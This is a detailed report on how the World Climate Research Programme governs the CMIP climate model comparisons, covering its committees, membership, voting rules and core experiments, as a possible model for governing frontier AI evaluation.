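# How the World Climate Research Programme governs climate model comparison, and which body could do the same for frontier AI evaluation

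## What CMIP compares and which committees run it

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research institutes around the world run the same simulations on their own climate models and publish the results in a common format. The project began in the mid-1990s and is now in its seventh phase, CMIP7. It belongs to the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which has three sponsors: the World Meteorological Organization, the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission of UNESCO and the International Science Council. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, uses CMIP results in its reports. Scientists and officials often use the names CMIP and IPCC interchangeably, but *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, a 2025 history of the project by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, stresses that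 the two are scientifically and organisationally separate.

### Models, experiments and forcings

A climate model is a computer program that uses equations of motion and thermodynamics to compute how the atmosphere, the ocean, the land surface, ice and living things change over time. It divides the planet into cells. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the current phase, reports that cells were tens of degrees across in the earliest models and are around a quarter of a degree today, which is still some 28 kilometres at the equator. Many important processes happen on smaller scales, so modellers approximate them with simplified formulas. Each model simplifies in its own way, as CMIP explains on its overview page. Two competent teams can therefore impose the same rise in carbon dioxide and get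 different amounts of warming.

A coupled model simulates the atmosphere, the ocean and how they affect each other. An atmosphere-only model needs sea surface temperatures as an input, which works for the recent past, where observations exist, but rules out any real simulation of the future. Some coupled models, called Earth system models, also include the carbon cycle. They can calculate the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air from emissions, while simpler models need the concentration as an input.

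In climate modelling, an experiment is a simulation that specifies what to hold fixed, what to change, and for how long. CMIP's early phases used two experiments. One was a control run that held conditions constant, and the other raised carbon dioxide by 1% a year, compounded, for 80 years, which doubled the concentration after about 70. The difference between the two runs is the model's response to carbon dioxide.

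The carbon dioxide in that second run is a forcing. *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (Eyring, Bony and colleagues, 2016) uses the word loosely for any input that modellers impose on a model, such as greenhouse gas concentrations, land use or aerosols from volcanic eruptions. It distinguishes this from "radiative forcing", which has a precise physical definition. Two models with identical gas concentrations will still compute different radiative forcings, because they calculate differently how radiation passes through the air.

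Common inputs make it easier to tell whether differences in results come from the models themselves. Suppose one model warms by three degrees over a long run and another by four. If the two modelling centres used different estimates of past volcanic eruptions, nobody can say how much of the extra degree comes from the model and how much from the eruptions. Eyring and colleagues therefore strongly prefer identical forcings in the historical runs that every centre must do, and leave the uncertainty in the inputs to separate experiments. They acknowledge that letting centres choose their own forcing data might better reflect that uncertainty.

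In the late 1980s, a project called FANGIO imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 19 configurations of atmospheric models. Because the change was identical, differences in the response had to come from the models, and no centre could have identified their cause by running only its own. According to Durack and colleagues, the project found that clouds were the major cause.

A centre that joins a model intercomparison project (MIP) agrees to use common inputs and to open its output to outside researchers. Durack and colleagues write that before MIPs, a model's output was mostly analysed by the centre that had built it or by that centre's close collaborators.

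Comparable models can still share an error. Dunne and colleagues report that observed trends in sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of the range that the CMIP6 models simulate, or outside it. The common protocol did not prevent this error, but it showed that the problem is not confined to one centre's model.

### From a handful of models to CMIP7

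CMIP grew out of a simpler comparison of atmosphere-only models. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020) traces that exercise to the WCRP's Joint Scientific Committee. At the end of the 1980s, the committee called for a systematic comparison because earlier efforts had stayed isolated. It persuaded the US Department of Energy to provide computers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and in 1990 it endorsed the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP). By 1995, 31 modelling centres had taken part, nearly the whole field. They joined partly because Livermore supplied computer time and many of the models had never been run for longer than a single annual cycle.

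Coupled models came next. After a workshop in California in October 1994, a WCRP steering group on coupled models set up a small CMIP Panel to plan the first phase. Eyring and colleagues describe a comparison of "a handful" of early models, while CMIP lists 18 for the first two phases.

| Phase | Planning began | Operations began | Experiments | Participants | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1996 | 1 | 18 models (with CMIP2) | about 1 gigabyte |
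| CMIP2 | 1997 | 1999 | 2 | 18 models (with CMIP1) | about 500 gigabytes |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 2004 | 12 | 25 models | 39 terabytes |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 2011 | 37 | 26 centres | 1.5 petabytes |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 2018 | 322 | 49 centres | over 16 petabytes |

The model counts in the table come from CMIP, and everything else comes from Durack and colleagues. One centre may enter several models, so counts of models and centres are not directly comparable, and the increase from 25 to 26 does not mean that CMIP5 barely grew.

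CMIP3 let any student or researcher download its data, whereas only a few groups had worked with the data from earlier phases. It was also the first phase to include scenarios of future emissions, and its planners timed it to serve the IPCC's fourth assessment. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue that open data widened the gap between the people who build models and the people who analyse them, and that CMIP as a whole favoured the most complex type of model over simpler ones from which researchers might learn more.

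There was no official CMIP4. After CMIP3, several centres quickly ran a small set of extra experiments, but the Panel decided that these did not justify a new phase. The next phase was named CMIP5 to match the IPCC's fifth report. It required so much work from the centres that it crowded out other research. CMIP6 therefore required only a short list of core experiments and let centres choose among the rest, but the total number of experiments on offer rose almost ninefold.

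People who know CMIP well disagree about whether this growth has benefited science, and download counts and data volume can't settle the question. Bjorn Stevens (2025), a former member of the CMIP Panel, wrote in a public comment on the history by Durack and colleagues that the field had learned most of what it could from CMIP by the time of CMIP3. He asked what the later effort had added, and faulted the history for treating quantity as a measure of quality. Ben Santer, who refereed the same paper, also wanted to read more about scientific lessons and less about infrastructure. But he credited CMIP with critical support for the IPCC's finding that human influence on the climate is unequivocal, because it let researchers check that finding across many models instead of one.

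CMIP7 is under way, some months late. In March 2025 the project's two governing panels expected the first data by the end of that year (WCRP, 2025). In April 2026 the Panel's co-chair reported in *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) and WCRP-ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)* that the first simulations had begun and that data should follow in May or June (Dunne, 2026). By 16 November 2026 researchers were presenting results from CMIP7 data at *All things CMIP7* (2026), a seminar run by the European modelling project EERIE. Little time is left for analysis before an IPCC deadline on 15 March 2027. CLIVAR, the WCRP's ocean and climate project, has scheduled a three-day analysis session for that January.

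### The chain of committees

Six bodies make up the structure around CMIP.

- The Joint Scientific Committee (JSC) is the top scientific committee of the WCRP, and under the rules in WCRP (2026) no recommendation by a WCRP group has any status until the JSC approves it.
- Earth System Modelling and Observations (ESMO), one of the WCRP's six core projects, coordinates its modelling and observation work under a Scientific Steering Group.
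- The Working Group on Coupled Modelling (WGCM) reviews and encourages the development of coupled models.
- The CMIP Panel designs the experiments and coordinates the scientific work around them.
- The Infrastructure Panel (WIP) sets the data standards and technical specifications that let researchers read every model's output in the same way.
- The CMIP International Project Office, which opened in March 2022 with the European Space Agency as its host, supports both panels with staff.

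The modelling centres, not these committees, run the climate models, with money from national funders. Before starting a new phase, the organisers ask the centres whether they want one. Durack and colleagues write that CMIP would end if the centres did not think the science worth the effort. The Earth System Grid Federation, a partnership of data centres that distributes the archived results, is also outside the committee structure. In April 2026 Dunne told the JSC that no formal agreement bound the federation to the WCRP or CMIP.

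### Who approves the Panel's proposals now

For two decades, the WGCM ran CMIP. A meeting of the WCRP's climate variability project created the WGCM in April 1997, so CMIP is slightly older than the WGCM, although CMIP's overview page credits the WGCM with founding it. The WGCM endorsed CMIP3 in October 2003 and approved the design of CMIP5 in 2008. In March 2023, it approved a new governance structure and new terms of reference for the Panel (CMIP, 2023). A year later, it endorsed the Panel's proposals for CMIP7, according to DKRZ (2024), the German computing centre that hosts ESMO's office.

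ESMO dates from 2023 and has since rearranged the groups beneath it. In May 2025 it told the JSC, in slides that WCRP published, that it planned to "revise and reframe" the WGCM's purpose. In October 2025 the WIP, formerly the WGCM Infrastructure Panel, moved from the WGCM to ESMO. Its terms of reference in WCRP (2024) had made it a WGCM panel, but CMIP's *WCRP ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)* now places it under ESMO's Scientific Steering Group.

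The WGCM was then relaunched with new members and a forum where modelling centres discuss how they develop their models. DKRZ (2026) counted around 40 participants at the forum's first session, in Kyoto in March 2026. WCRP's *Earth System Modelling & Observations*, a presentation by ESMO's chairs to the JSC in April 2026, lists the WGCM, marked "relaunch", alongside CMIP and the WIP among ESMO's projects and panels.

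CMIP's documents differ on which body directs the CMIP Panel. In April 2025, CMIP stated on its overview page that both panels worked at the direction of the WGCM, but by July 2026 it had replaced the WGCM with ESMO on that page. CMIP kept the old wording on its governance page in March 2026, and in April it still described the Panel on another page as a WGCM subcommittee, above a list of members from March 2023. Those two pages seem out of date. The Panel's terms of reference are harder to dismiss, since the version that CMIP (2024) published in September 2024 makes it a panel of the WGCM.

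The relaunched group's remit does not settle whether it still approves the Panel's proposals either. In its 2026 call for members, WCRP describes a group that promotes model comparisons and advises on tuning and evaluation, but does not mention approving proposals. This omission does not show that the group lost the power, because WCRP's older terms of reference do not spell it out either. The WGCM seems to have approved CMIP's designs by custom and through its general oversight of the project.

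The Panel probably now answers to ESMO's Scientific Steering Group, with the JSC above it. The public record doesn't make clear who now gives the formal approval that the WGCM gave in 2024. CMIP also deals directly with the JSC, which treats it as a "flagship activity" with ESMO. In April 2026 the two panels' leaders took proposals for agreements with outside partners straight to the JSC, which agreed to pursue them. The uncertainty over formal approval hardly matters for CMIP7, because the WGCM endorsed its main proposals before the reorganisation, but it will matter at the next large decision. ESMO and CMIP are already discussing who should govern the forcing data, and Dunne has asked the JSC whether the WCRP's structure must change if CMIP is to deliver data continuously.

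The arrangement is relevant to frontier AI evaluation, which tests the most capable AI models for abilities, dangerous uses and unwanted behaviour. No common scientific body sets these tests. Rival developers' models often face different tests under different conditions, so a gap between two published scores may come from the tests instead of the models. Climate modellers had much the same problem before AMIP, and they dealt with it through committees that could not compel anyone to take part.

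## Who sits on the committees and how they decide

The CMIP Panel proposes simulations that occupy other institutes' supercomputers for months, but it cannot order anyone to run them. Modelling centres therefore need reason to trust that its members know their subject and are not designing the simulations to favour their own models. For most of CMIP's history, the procedures meant to secure that trust were largely informal. The WGCM approved detailed rules for the Panel in March 2023 and for the Infrastructure Panel (WIP) in October 2024.

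### An appointment, step by step

In March 2025, CMIP (2025) invited nominations to the Panel, including self-nominations, and gave candidates a month to apply. The Panel wanted more expertise in land, ice and carbon cycle modelling, in machine learning for coupled models, and in forcings. Candidates had to have an employer, could not have served on the Panel for more than six years, and could not hold a vote on any other group under ESMO. Scientists with a non-voting seat on another group or a place on a temporary task team could still apply.

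The selection has four stages.

1. Reviewers read the applications blind. Candidates leave out photographs, personal details and publication lists. The reviewers draw up a shortlist and check it against the WCRP's principles on diversity.
2. The reviewers read the shortlisted applications again, this time with all the information in them. The Panel's co-chairs use the results to rank the candidates.
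3. Each candidate on the ranked list names a supervisor or line manager who can confirm support for the application.
4. The WGCM receives the ranked list as a recommendation and gives final approval.

The blind stage prevents a weak application from getting through the first cut because of a famous name or a long list of papers. It protects only that cut, because the co-chairs know who the candidates are when they rank them later. The third stage effectively lets the employer veto a candidate, since it will be paying for the new member's time.

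CMIP's *WIP Terms of Reference* (2024) gives more detail on the last stage. For an ordinary seat, the co-chairs rank two or three candidates, and a liaison member from the WGCM accepts the ranking or proposes another until the two sides agree. For a co-chair's seat, the whole WIP ranks the candidates. Nobody may tell the candidates anything before the parent body has approved. Members who cannot agree on a shortlist may ask the WGCM, and if necessary ESMO's Scientific Steering Group, to arbitrate, but scientific disagreements follow other procedures.

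The JSC approves appointments to the steering groups of WCRP's core projects, and its approval is not automatic. In April 2026 it held back two nominations from GEWEX, the core project on energy and water. WCRP says the reason was a lack of members from the global South.

CMIP's *Open call for new WIP co-chair* (2026) describes the same four stages, but the ranked list now goes to ESMO's Steering Group instead of the WGCM for the final decision. The Steering Group may well decide Panel appointments too, since the Panel also now seems to sit under ESMO.

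### Who pays for the work

CMIP does not pay the members of either panel. It may cover travel case by case, but the sums are small. *CMIP Annual Report 2023-2024* (Dingley, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2024) puts the year's travel support for the whole community at €68,000, with a fifth of it for Panel members who represented CMIP at events.

An ordinary Panel member attends a two-hour meeting every month or two, mostly online, and takes on papers, workshops and liaison work in between. CMIP expects co-chairs of the WIP to give much more time, at least a quarter of a full-time post for a term of years. A large national laboratory can spare that time more easily than a small university department, so unpaid service probably favours candidates from well-funded institutes, whatever the selection panel intends.

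The CMIP International Project Office has paid staff. The European Space Agency (ESA) hosts the office and pays a contractor, HE Space Operations, to run it. The European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service adds a liaison officer for a quarter of the working week. By mid-2024 the office had five staff and was almost halfway through its first five-year term, which would therefore end in 2027.

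ESA has a stake in CMIP's choices beyond the Project Office. According to WCRP, ESA also pays for some of the forcing datasets, and it and the US Department of Energy share the cost of a new system for evaluating CMIP7 models. The Project Office has no vote on either panel, but it collects the applications, prepares agendas with the co-chairs and keeps the panels' papers, and its staff wrote the first draft of the WIP's rules. A secretariat in that position can have a good deal of influence. The office also depends heavily on one funder.

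### Term limits and the 2023 reform

A Panel member serves for up to four years and can then receive two extensions of two years each, for a maximum of eight years. The WIP has the same limits for ordinary members. A WIP member who becomes co-chair starts a new term, but nobody may serve more than ten years in all without special permission from ESMO's Steering Group. CLIVAR limits members of its own panels to seven years, including any time as chair.

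Many of the Panel's past members would have had to leave earlier under these limits. Of the twelve former members CMIP lists, seven served for more than eight years, one of them partly in a non-voting seat. Gerald Meehl, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, and Ronald Stouffer, of the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, each served from 1995 to 2020 and between them chaired the Panel from its beginning until 2013. Two others served for 17 years.

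The reform began when the Panel's chair, Jean-François Lamarque, left in September 2022. The WGCM's co-chairs proposed Helene Hewitt of the UK Met Office as his successor, and the group accepted her that November. The following March, the WGCM approved rules that added a second co-chair so that the Panel would no longer depend on one person, and John Dunne took that post. *CMIP Annual Report 2022-2023* (Dingley, O'Rourke and Turner, 2023) describes the new structure. A Core Panel of up to eight people, including the co-chairs, makes the decisions. A wider group around it includes the leaders of the task teams and representatives of related bodies.

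The Panel reserved two of the eight seats for scientists from the global South (Hewitt, Dunne and O'Rourke, *Future of CMIP and CMIP7*, presented to the JSC in May 2023). More than 40 people applied, and the seats went to Frédéric Bonou, who works in Benin, and Tereza Cavazos, who works in Mexico. CMIP had also used an open call to fill its first seven task teams, which prepare proposals for the panels. Nearly 150 people applied, but three quarters of the applicants, and of those accepted, worked in Europe or North America. Reserving seats did more to widen the membership than open competition, which did little on its own.

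WIP members who reach their term limit lose their vote but can still have influence. They can stay on as emeritus members, who are non-voting advisers, and the WIP may renew that status every year without limit. In September 2025, two emeritus members who had joined the WIP in 2014, Martin Juckes and Karl Taylor, were still co-leading task teams. This was partly deliberate. When the WGCM confirmed the WIP's rules, it let members whose terms had run out stay until the end of 2025 so that they could train their successors. Few people know how CMIP's data standards fit together, and a strict limit could have removed most of them at once.

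### Consensus, votes and silence

Both panels decide by consensus. If the WIP cannot reach consensus, its 2024 rules require a vote with a two-thirds majority and a quorum of 75% of the voting members. The WIP can have up to eight voting members, including its two co-chairs, and with all eight seats filled, at least six members must take part. The rules do not make clear whether the two-thirds applies to those taking part or to the full membership. If six of eight members took part, a proposal would need four votes under the first reading and six under the second.

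| Voting members taking part (of 8) | Votes needed: two-thirds of those taking part | Votes needed: two-thirds of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | no quorum | no quorum |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |

On the looser reading, four people, half of the membership, can pass a decision at a meeting of six, while the stricter reading requires all six to agree. On either reading, any three members can stop a proposal by voting against it, or by staying away so that the meeting has no quorum. On the stricter reading, one vote against is enough at a meeting of six, and two are enough at a meeting of seven.

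Some WIP decisions also need approval from its parent body, the WGCM. To prevent delays, the WIP may treat a decision as approved if the WGCM's liaison member has not answered within a month and after two reminders. The last reminder must give the date on which the decision will be treated as approved. For software projects, the WIP can also agree by consensus to let named members work through the details in regular reviews, but it must still approve by consensus any result it intends to publish.

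These are the 2024 rules, and they may have changed. WCRP issued a new version in October 2025, when the WIP moved under ESMO (WCRP, 2025). The appointment rules were clauses 14 to 19 in 2024 and are clauses 15 to 20 in CMIP's 2026 call, so the WIP has probably added at least one clause before them. The renumbering doesn't show whether the majority or the quorum changed.

The WIP's figures may not apply to the CMIP Panel either. The 2023 reform committed the Panel to deciding by consensus, and Dingley and colleagues mention no quorum or majority for it. But the Panel does sometimes vote, as it did on 12 March 2024 to close its task team on data citation, which had finished its work. WCRP tells all its bodies to put detailed voting procedures in their terms of reference, so the Panel presumably has some. They may resemble the WIP's, because ESMO issued a template and the appointment clauses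 in both panels' 2024 rules had the same numbers. But the WIP asked for several changes to the template, and the voting rule may have been one of them.

The two panels share a public decision log. According to CMIP, it lists each proposal, the meeting that discussed it, and whether the panels accepted or rejected it. CMIP does not mention reasons or vote counts. Outsiders can therefore check what the panels decided, but may learn little about why.

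Dingley and colleagues describe several proposals that succeeded. In July 2023 both panels approved a plan for drawing up the list of variables that centres should save from their CMIP7 runs. The WIP required minimum documentation for every model and agreed to set up a joint team with the Earth System Grid Federation to check the quality of uploaded data. Both panels accepted the citation team's recommendations before the Panel closed the team. At a meeting in Hamburg in March 2024, the Panel settled which experiments would make up the Assessment Fast Track, the compact set meant for the next IPCC report.

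Dingley and colleagues name no proposal that either panel rejected. This is only weak evidence that the panels approve everything, because task teams work with a Panel member and consult widely before they submit a proposal. A bad idea is therefore more likely to change or disappear before submission than to be formally rejected. For example, centres and the wider community commented on the Fast Track in two rounds before the Hamburg meeting.

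### Disclosure instead of exclusion

The WCRP uses the IPCC's definition of a conflict of interest (WCRP, 2025). It covers any current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Members must also disclose anything that would lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity. A literal reading would often include a job at a modelling centre. For instance, a member whose centre lacks the resources for long simulations has a professional interest in keeping the required simulations short.

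The WIP's rules do not bar such a person. Before any meeting where decisions will be made, members review their own interests and disclose possible conflicts to the co-chairs and the Project Office. At the meeting, the co-chairs ask whether everyone has done so. A member with a conflict can take part in the matter only if the co-chairs consent. The co-chairs can remove a member for hiding a conflict, missing two meetings in a row without an excuse, or breaking the WCRP's code of conduct, but they must give the WGCM their reasons.

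The co-chairs therefore have a lot of influence, and they also choose the ordinary members. The rules refer them to a best-practice note from the Project Office, but do not themselves specify who decides when a co-chair has a conflict of interest. The approach to conflicts in appointments is similarly mild. Members of the selection panel declare any conflict over the shortlisted candidates and may still score all of them, although CMIP can disregard their scores.

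Even modest separation of roles has proved hard to maintain. Under the WIP's 2024 rules, leaders of its task teams should not be WIP members where possible, to avoid conflicts of interest. Yet six of the eight people whom CMIP listed as WIP co-chairs or ordinary members in September 2025 also co-led a task team, so they could help decide on proposals from their own teams. The most likely explanation is that too few people have both the right knowledge and enough spare time. CMIP6 had the same kind of overlap. WCRP noted at the time that the planned reviewers of proposed MIPs included the modelling groups and the co-chairs of other MIPs.

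### Whose employees have the votes

If the rules do not exclude interested parties, the panels' neutrality depends on who their members are. These were the Core Panel's voting members in March 2025, before any appointments from that spring's call.

| Member | Employer | Country | Since | Employer helps build a CMIP model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Dunne (co-chair) | Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory | US | 2023 | yes |
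| Helene Hewitt (co-chair) | Met Office | UK | 2022 | yes |
| Julie Arblaster | Monash University | Australia | 2020 | no |
| Frédéric Bonou | National University of Sciences, Technologies, Engineering and Mathematics | Benin | 2024 | no |
| Olivier Boucher | Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace | France | 2023 | yes |
| Tereza Cavazos | CICESE research centre | Mexico | 2024 | no |
| Tomoki Miyakawa | University of Tokyo | Japan | 2023 | yes, jointly |
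| Robert Pincus | Columbia University | US | 2020 | no |

The eight members work for eight different employers in seven countries, and four of them work for an institute that builds a model or helps to build one. Affiliations probably understate the ties, because university scientists often contribute to a centre's model. Modelling institutes were better represented among the twelve former members, at least ten of whom worked for institutes that built CMIP models. All twelve worked in six countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the US.

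Very few centres have a vote. Of the 49 that took part in CMIP6, about 45 had no employee among these eight. Panel members do not sit as delegates, and neither do members of the WIP. Under the WIP's rules, members are appointed for their personal expertise and asked to look beyond their existing affiliations.

National balance is worse in the wider group. The March 2025 list, including non-voting and extended members, has 30 people from 13 countries. Fourteen work in the US or the UK, and only three work in Africa or Latin America. Neither this list nor the WIP's list from September 2025 includes anyone who works in China, although several Chinese institutes run models for CMIP. The WIP's only member from China, Yuqi Bai of Tsinghua University, left in 2024.

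The leadership was even narrower. From March 2023 until 2025, all four co-chairs of the two panels worked in the US or the UK, and two of them, Hewitt and Matthew Mizielinski, worked for the Met Office. This broke no rule, because the bar on a second vote applies to individuals and the WIP's 2024 terms do not stop one employer from supplying a co-chair to each panel. The leadership became less concentrated in 2025, when James Anstey, from Canada's environment ministry, replaced Paul Durack as co-chair of the WIP.

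The panels' members have an interest in the outcome and say so, so the panels are not neutral in the way a court is. Three safeguards protect the other centres. No institute dominates the vote, members have to declare their interests, and they eventually have to leave. The votes on the Panel are well spread, but the co-chairs' posts were not. Rotation has barely had time to work, because nobody appointed since the 2023 reform has yet reached the eight-year limit.

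### Government by participants

The main argument for letting participants govern is practical. Centres can refuse to run experiments, and a panel of outsiders could design an elegant set that hardly any centre would run. It helps to have people on the Panel who know how much work an experiment will take and which instructions will cause trouble. Mizielinski, for example, calculated that a centre running every Fast Track experiment would have to simulate at least 6,998 years.

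This argument looks weaker in light of CMIP6. According to CMIP's membership list, the Panel had seven members while it designed that phase, and five of them worked for institutes that ran models. The phase still overloaded the centres. Dingley and colleagues report that centres complained of too many experiments, late forcing data and a list of required variables that kept changing. Having modellers on a committee does not guarantee that it will notice the burden on other centres. The surveys and consultations that followed CMIP6 may have done more to shrink the Fast Track than the modellers on the Panel did.

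People who build the same kind of model may also overlook the same problems. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues complained that CMIP favoured the most complex models, and a committee of people who build them has little reason to object. Bjorn Stevens shows that insiders can be severe critics, but his public comment on CMIP's history came years after he left the Panel. Scientists who only use the data, and countries with no model of their own, have had less chance to object from inside, though the two reserved seats are a start.

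On balance, there is a good case for having participants on the Panel as long as its main job is to set common experiments. A biased decision, such as a deadline that suits one centre's computers, would do some harm. But every centre gets the same instructions, can see them in advance, and can decline. It would be much harder to defend having the same people rank one another's models.

Full separation would also have drawbacks. Most of the expertise is in the centres and the universities that work with them, and the Panel accepts only people who have an employer. In April 2026 the JSC took up a small part of this problem when it promised guidance on members of ESMO's Steering Group who come from the private sector or have no affiliation. It said that these members should be active scientists and declare any conflicts of interest. A panel of independent experts would probably also need salaries,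 which WCRP is in no position to pay. At the same meeting, WCRP reported significant cuts to its funding, including the loss of its US grant.

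## How the core experiments and their common inputs are chosen

The CMIP Panel's most far-reaching choice is the set of simulations it asks every modelling group to run. CMIP calls the core experiments the DECK, short for Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima (*klima* is Greek for climate). When the Panel introduced the DECK with CMIP6, it consisted of four experiments, and the Panel also required a simulation of the climate since 1850. These five runs show how a model behaves in general, which researchers need to know before they use the model to study monsoons, ice sheets or future emissions.

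### What each experiment reveals

Eyring and colleagues set the following minimum lengths for CMIP6.

| Experiment | What the modelling centre imposes | Minimum length | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere-only run (AMIP) | Observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, 1979–2014 | 36 years | Errors that arise in the atmosphere or over land |
| Pre-industrial control | Conditions of about 1850, held constant | 500 years | Natural variability and slow drift |
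| Abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide | Four times the 1850 concentration from the first day | 150 years | Climate sensitivity and feedbacks |
| Gradual increase in carbon dioxide | A rise of 1% a year, compounded | 150 years | How fast the model warms while the gas is still rising |
| Historical run | Estimated changes in gases, aerosols, land use, sunlight and volcanoes, 1850–2014 | 165 years | How well the model reproduces the observed record |

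The five runs add up to 1,001 simulated years.

In the atmosphere-only run, observations replace the model's ocean, so any large errors that remain must come from the atmosphere, the land or their interaction. For example, if a model produces too little rain over India in both this run and its coupled simulations, its builders have reason to examine its clouds before its ocean. Weather varies randomly between runs even when the sea surface is the same, so Eyring and colleagues advise centres to repeat the run from slightly different starting points, at least three times for most studies.

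The control run is the baseline for the other coupled experiments. The centre holds greenhouse gases, land use, sunlight and the Earth's orbit fixed, so any change in the simulated climate must come from the model itself. Some of that change is natural variability, such as warm and cool decades, and the rest is drift. The deep ocean can take thousands of simulated years to settle, and few centres can run the model that long beforehand, so they start the control while the ocean is still adjusting. Researchers subtract the control from each experiment to remove the drift, so the control must last at least as long as the experiment. A centre that simulates 1850 to 2300 therefore needs a control of at least 450 years.

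Even constant conditions involve choices. Volcanic eruptions occasionally cooled the planet after 1850. If the control had no volcanic aerosol, its ocean would settle into a slightly warmer state, and the eruptions in the historical run would then cause an artificial drop in ocean heat and sea level. Eyring and colleagues therefore have centres impose a thin, constant volcanic haze throughout the control, equal to the average effect of eruptions between 1850 and 2014. No real year had such a constant haze, but it makes the two runs easier to compare. The label "pre-industrial" is also loose, because greenhouse gases from human activity were already adding about 0.25 watts per square metre to the Earth's energy balance by 1850.

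Researchers can compare the historical run directly with measurements, but they may struggle to explain a mismatch, because the model may respond too strongly, the forcing data may be wrong, or the real climate may have had an unusual decade. The two carbon dioxide experiments are less realistic but much easier to interpret, because only one input changes.

### Climate sensitivity, worked through

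Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Running a model until it stops warming would take far too long, so researchers estimate the end point from the first 150 years after an abrupt quadrupling. Eyring and colleagues credit the method to a 2004 paper by Jonathan Gregory and co-authors. It relies on a simple approximation:

N = F − λT

Here T is the warming relative to the control, in degrees Celsius. N is the energy imbalance at the top of the atmosphere, in watts per square metre, which is incoming sunlight minus the energy the planet reflects or radiates to space. Warming stops when N reaches zero. F is the radiative forcing from the extra carbon dioxide, and λ is the additional energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming.

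In an invented example, a model has warmed by 2.0 degrees early in the run and the imbalance is 5.0. By the end, it has warmed by 4.5 degrees and the imbalance has fallen to 2.0.

- The imbalance fell by 3.0 while the temperature rose by 2.5, so λ is 3.0 / 2.5 = 1.2.
- Extending the line back to zero warming gives the forcing: F = 5.0 + 1.2 × 2.0 = 7.4.
- Extending it forward to zero imbalance gives the final warming: T = 7.4 / 1.2, or about 6.2 degrees.
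- Forcing rises roughly with the logarithm of the concentration, so a quadrupling counts as two doublings. Half of 6.2 gives a climate sensitivity of about 3.1 degrees.

In practice, researchers fit the line through all the yearly averages instead of two points.

The gradual experiment gives a lower number because the ocean is still absorbing heat when carbon dioxide reaches double its starting level. The forcing at that point is 3.7 watts per square metre. If the ocean is still absorbing 1.3 watts per square metre, the same equation gives a warming so far of (3.7 − 1.3) / 1.2 = 2.0 degrees. This figure, the transient climate response, is more useful to planners for the coming decades than the equilibrium value. In models with a carbon cycle, researchers can also calculate the emissions that would have produced the imposed rise in carbon dioxide, and so how much warming each tonne of carbon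 causes.

The estimate of 3.1 degrees depends on the points staying on a straight line, and in many models they do not. Suppose λ falls to 0.8 after year 150. The final warming is then 4.5 + 2.0 / 0.8 = 7.0 degrees, and the sensitivity is 3.5 instead of 3.1. This is why Dunne and colleagues recommend 300 years for this experiment in CMIP7. They also warn that in some models the response to a doubling of CO2 is quite different from half the response to a quadrupling. The optional Assessment Fast Track includes a direct doubling experiment to check for this difference.

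### Four criteria for a core experiment

Eyring and colleagues list four requirements that guided the choice of the DECK.

1. The experiments provide continuity across past and future phases of CMIP.
2. They change as little as possible over time.
3. They are well established, and include simulations that centres run anyway while developing a model.
4. They are relatively independent of the forcings and scientific aims of any one phase.

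All four DECK experiments were part of CMIP5's core, and all but the abrupt quadrupling predate CMIP5. The third criterion keeps the extra computing small, because a centre that already runs a control and a quadrupling to test each new version of its model can submit those runs to CMIP.

Eyring and colleagues acknowledge that the atmosphere-only run does not quite meet the fourth criterion, because its sea surface temperatures and other inputs change as observers revise their data. The Panel used its judgement and kept the run because it is simple and routine, and because sea surface temperatures dominate the result so strongly that runs from different phases should still be comparable for most purposes.

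### How six candidates became four

The WGCM settled the contents of the DECK at a meeting in Grainau, Germany, on 8–10 October 2014. A year earlier it had proposed six experiments: the four in the final DECK, a simulation of the twentieth century, and a simulation of the future under RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario from CMIP5. WCRP's *Report of the eighteen session of the Working Group on Coupled Modeling* (2015) records the discussion.

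Several participants wanted the DECK to stay small, within centres' resources and close to what they already did. Others insisted on keeping both the historical and the future simulation, partly for practical reasons. On the second day, when the modelling centres' representatives joined, participants pointed out that several institutes had to produce projections as part of their official duties.

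The future simulation raised three problems. Its inputs were specific to one phase of CMIP and would arrive on that phase's timetable. Some centres might also be unable to run all six experiments. And if every model in the world ran the same single scenario, people might treat it as "the" reference projection, although its designers had meant it as one possibility among several. Including a high and a low scenario would have reduced that risk, but every centre would have had to run another long simulation. The WGCM instead left future scenarios to a specialised project, ScenarioMIP.

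Timing and changing inputs were also reasons to take the historical run out of the DECK. Estimates of past emissions and land use improve from one phase to the next, so two historical runs by the same model can differ because of the data alone. The WGCM removed the run from the DECK but kept it compulsory for CMIP6, and Eyring and colleagues had centres label it by phase, as in "CMIP6 historical". The change did not reduce the centres' work, but it separated the experiments meant to last for decades from one that would need replacing every few years.

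Participants also considered two experiments that test the land or ocean part of a model on its own, driven by prescribed atmospheric conditions. They rejected both because not every centre was used to running them. A Chinese group, FIO, still argued for the ocean experiment on the last day, saying it would help trace errors in coupled models. A WGCM co-chair replied that it could be reconsidered in a future phase. An idealised experiment on aerosols was also left out.

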